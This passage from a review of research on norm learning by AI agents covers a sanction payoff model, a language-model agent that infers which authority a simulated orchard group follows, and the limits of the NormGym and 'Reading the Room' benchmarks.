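The newcomers in NormGym and *Reading the Room* had to learn a norm from scratch. In many societies this is easier because a chief, a council of elders or a court announces what is forbidden. But several bodies may make announcements, and the group may ignore some of them. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave a language-model agent the task of finding out which body the group treats as authoritative.

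Their argument starts from the need to coordinate punishment. Let u be what an agent gains from an act and v what other agents' sanctions cost it. Its payoff is then:

u′ = u − v

Suppose an agent gains 2 by taking fruit that the group would do better to leave, but loses 3 if the whole group sanctions it. Taking the fruit then leaves it 1 worse off. But if half the group follows a different authority and does not object, the agent loses only 1.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead. Sanctions work when members agree on what to punish, and an institution can bring about that agreement by ruling on each act in public. Once all the others follow its rulings, no member gains by punishing according to its own standard.

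Sarkar and colleagues tested newcomers in a simulated orchard, where institutions approve or disapprove of ways of harvesting and scripted agents follow one of these institutions or none. Some newcomers had a module that infers from the others' behaviour which institution they follow, then weighs each possible action against the sanctions it would bring under that institution's rulings. Agents with the module found the right institution faster than agents without it. They were also better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed, such as a sign demanding tips in a restaurant where nobody tips.

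EMIL-A also checked what it heard against what people did, but one norm at a time. A newcomer that has found the right institution learns all its norms together and can follow a new ruling without waiting to see someone punished for breaking it. The newcomer only has to pick one complete set of norms from a short list, much as it would use Bayesian odds to choose between familiar societies A and B. Sarkar and colleagues did not go that far. Their orchard contains one group with at most one authority, whereas the duelling officers answered to both the law and their fellow officers. The method also requires somebody to have announced the norms, which the staff of the care home have not done.

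### Words and counts

Every older algorithm could describe norms only in terms its designers supplied, such as a list of acts, a map of roads or a grammar. A language model can write "the queue bends left at the counter" without being given a list of possible queues. It can also interpret remarks and reactions, which other components had to classify for EMIL-A and the Otago agents. The Contrastive module uses a language model to judge whether the group's replies address the question, and treats unhelpful replies as a sign that the newcomer broke the norm. This is progress, although neither test required much interpretation. A reply of "No response." is plainly unhelpful, and NormGym marks the sanctions for the agent.

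The older algorithms are better at keeping count. The recommender for virtual worlds recorded how often each act went unpunished, and plan recognition treated an avoided shortcut as evidence. The models in NormGym made almost no use of either kind of information. Neither of the 2026 tests included any of the older algorithms. They might have done well on NormGym if given the list of all 50 norms, which a real newcomer would not have. A red X follows every violation and nothing else, so a program with the list could delete each norm that disagreed with what it saw, and would probably soon have only the right norm or a few near-equivalents left.

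A combined approach could have a language model propose norms and a program check each one against the full record. The program would have rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's six-cell rule at the first move that broke it and went unpunished. It would not have helped when a model mistook a habit that everyone shares for a norm, because the record can't contradict that mistake until somebody breaks the habit without being punished.

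A newcomer using either approach would not know which society its record described. *Reading the Room* has one newcomer and one stable group, and in NormGym the norm stays fixed throughout an episode. NormGym moves the newcomer from the café to a library or a bank, but the same norm always applies there, so the newcomer does best by assuming that it has not changed societies. That assumption would be wrong in any library that had its own rules. NormGym would need only a small change to test for this. The library's norm would sometimes differ from the café's, and the newcomer would keep learning after it arrived.
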